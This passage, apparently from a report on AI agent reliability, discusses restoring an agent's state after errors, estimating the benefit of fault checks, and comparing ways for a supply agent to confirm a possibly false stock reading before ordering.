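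An incomplete restoration can mislead the agent. In one run, the agent scrolled through what it assumed was an open font menu, although a terminal window covered the screen. When the researchers restored the state themselves, EvoCUA-32B solved more of its failed tasks by resuming from an earlier step than by starting over, especially when it had few attempts. This suggests that exact snapshots are more promising than asking an agent to undo its own actions, although a snapshot can't undo an order or a sent report.

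### From detection to better outcomes

Detecting a fault improves the outcome only if the fault would have caused a failure and the agent can do something about it. A rough estimate of the gain is

gain = f × d × r − h,

where *f* is the share of runs that a fault would make fail, *d* is the share of those faults that the check detects, *r* is the share of detected cases that the agent then rescues, and *h* is the share of all runs that the check ruins. If *f* is 10%, *d* is 46% and *r* is 30%, the check rescues 1.4% of runs. It would lower overall success if it ruined 2%.

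Notices that offer other tools and prompt notes about explicit errors have the strongest evidence of improving outcomes, but that evidence comes only from tests with many planted faults. Gates have also improved outcomes where the rules are clear. Selective refreshing has shown a small gain with one model, and the gains from returning to an earlier state are uncertain. The evidence on shell-command checks concerns detection rather than outcomes.

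### The options for the stock reading

The best check for the supply agent depends on whether the false reading is brief or lasting, and on which side of the limit it falls:

| Measure | Brief reading of 48, true stock 52 | Lasting reading of 48, true stock 52 | Brief reading of 52, true stock 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the type and range | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare with yesterday's stock and usual use | Flags it | Flags it on the first day | Flags it |
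| Confirm the stock just before an order | Prevents the order | Misses it | Never runs |
| Repeat every reading from 47 to 52 | Prevents the order | Misses it | Finds the shortage |
| Cancel the order afterwards | Works if someone notices | Works if someone notices | Nothing to cancel |

Confirming the stock just before an order adds one query per order. If each reading has an independent 2% chance of being falsely low, requiring two low readings reduces the chance of an unnecessary order from 2% to 0.04%. The readings must be independent, because a tool that stores its last answer may return the same false figure twice. A check every nine steps, as Fan and colleagues recommend, would come too late.

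The surrounding program, rather than the agent, should make this query. Telling an agent to check every result did not help in Kraishan's experiment, and a check that the program runs separately adds no text to the agent's history when the readings agree. If the readings differ, the program can hold the order and ask a member of staff to count the items on the shelf.

An agent that confirms readings only before ordering will miss a shortage that the tool hides, because it sees no reason to order. If the tool is wrong by at most three units, repeating every reading from 47 to 52 checks for both false and hidden shortages. In the earlier example, the stock was in this range on 10 of 200 mornings, so this would take about one extra query every 20 mornings. To detect a lasting error, the agent still needs a different source, such as a count by hand or a calculation from deliveries and use.
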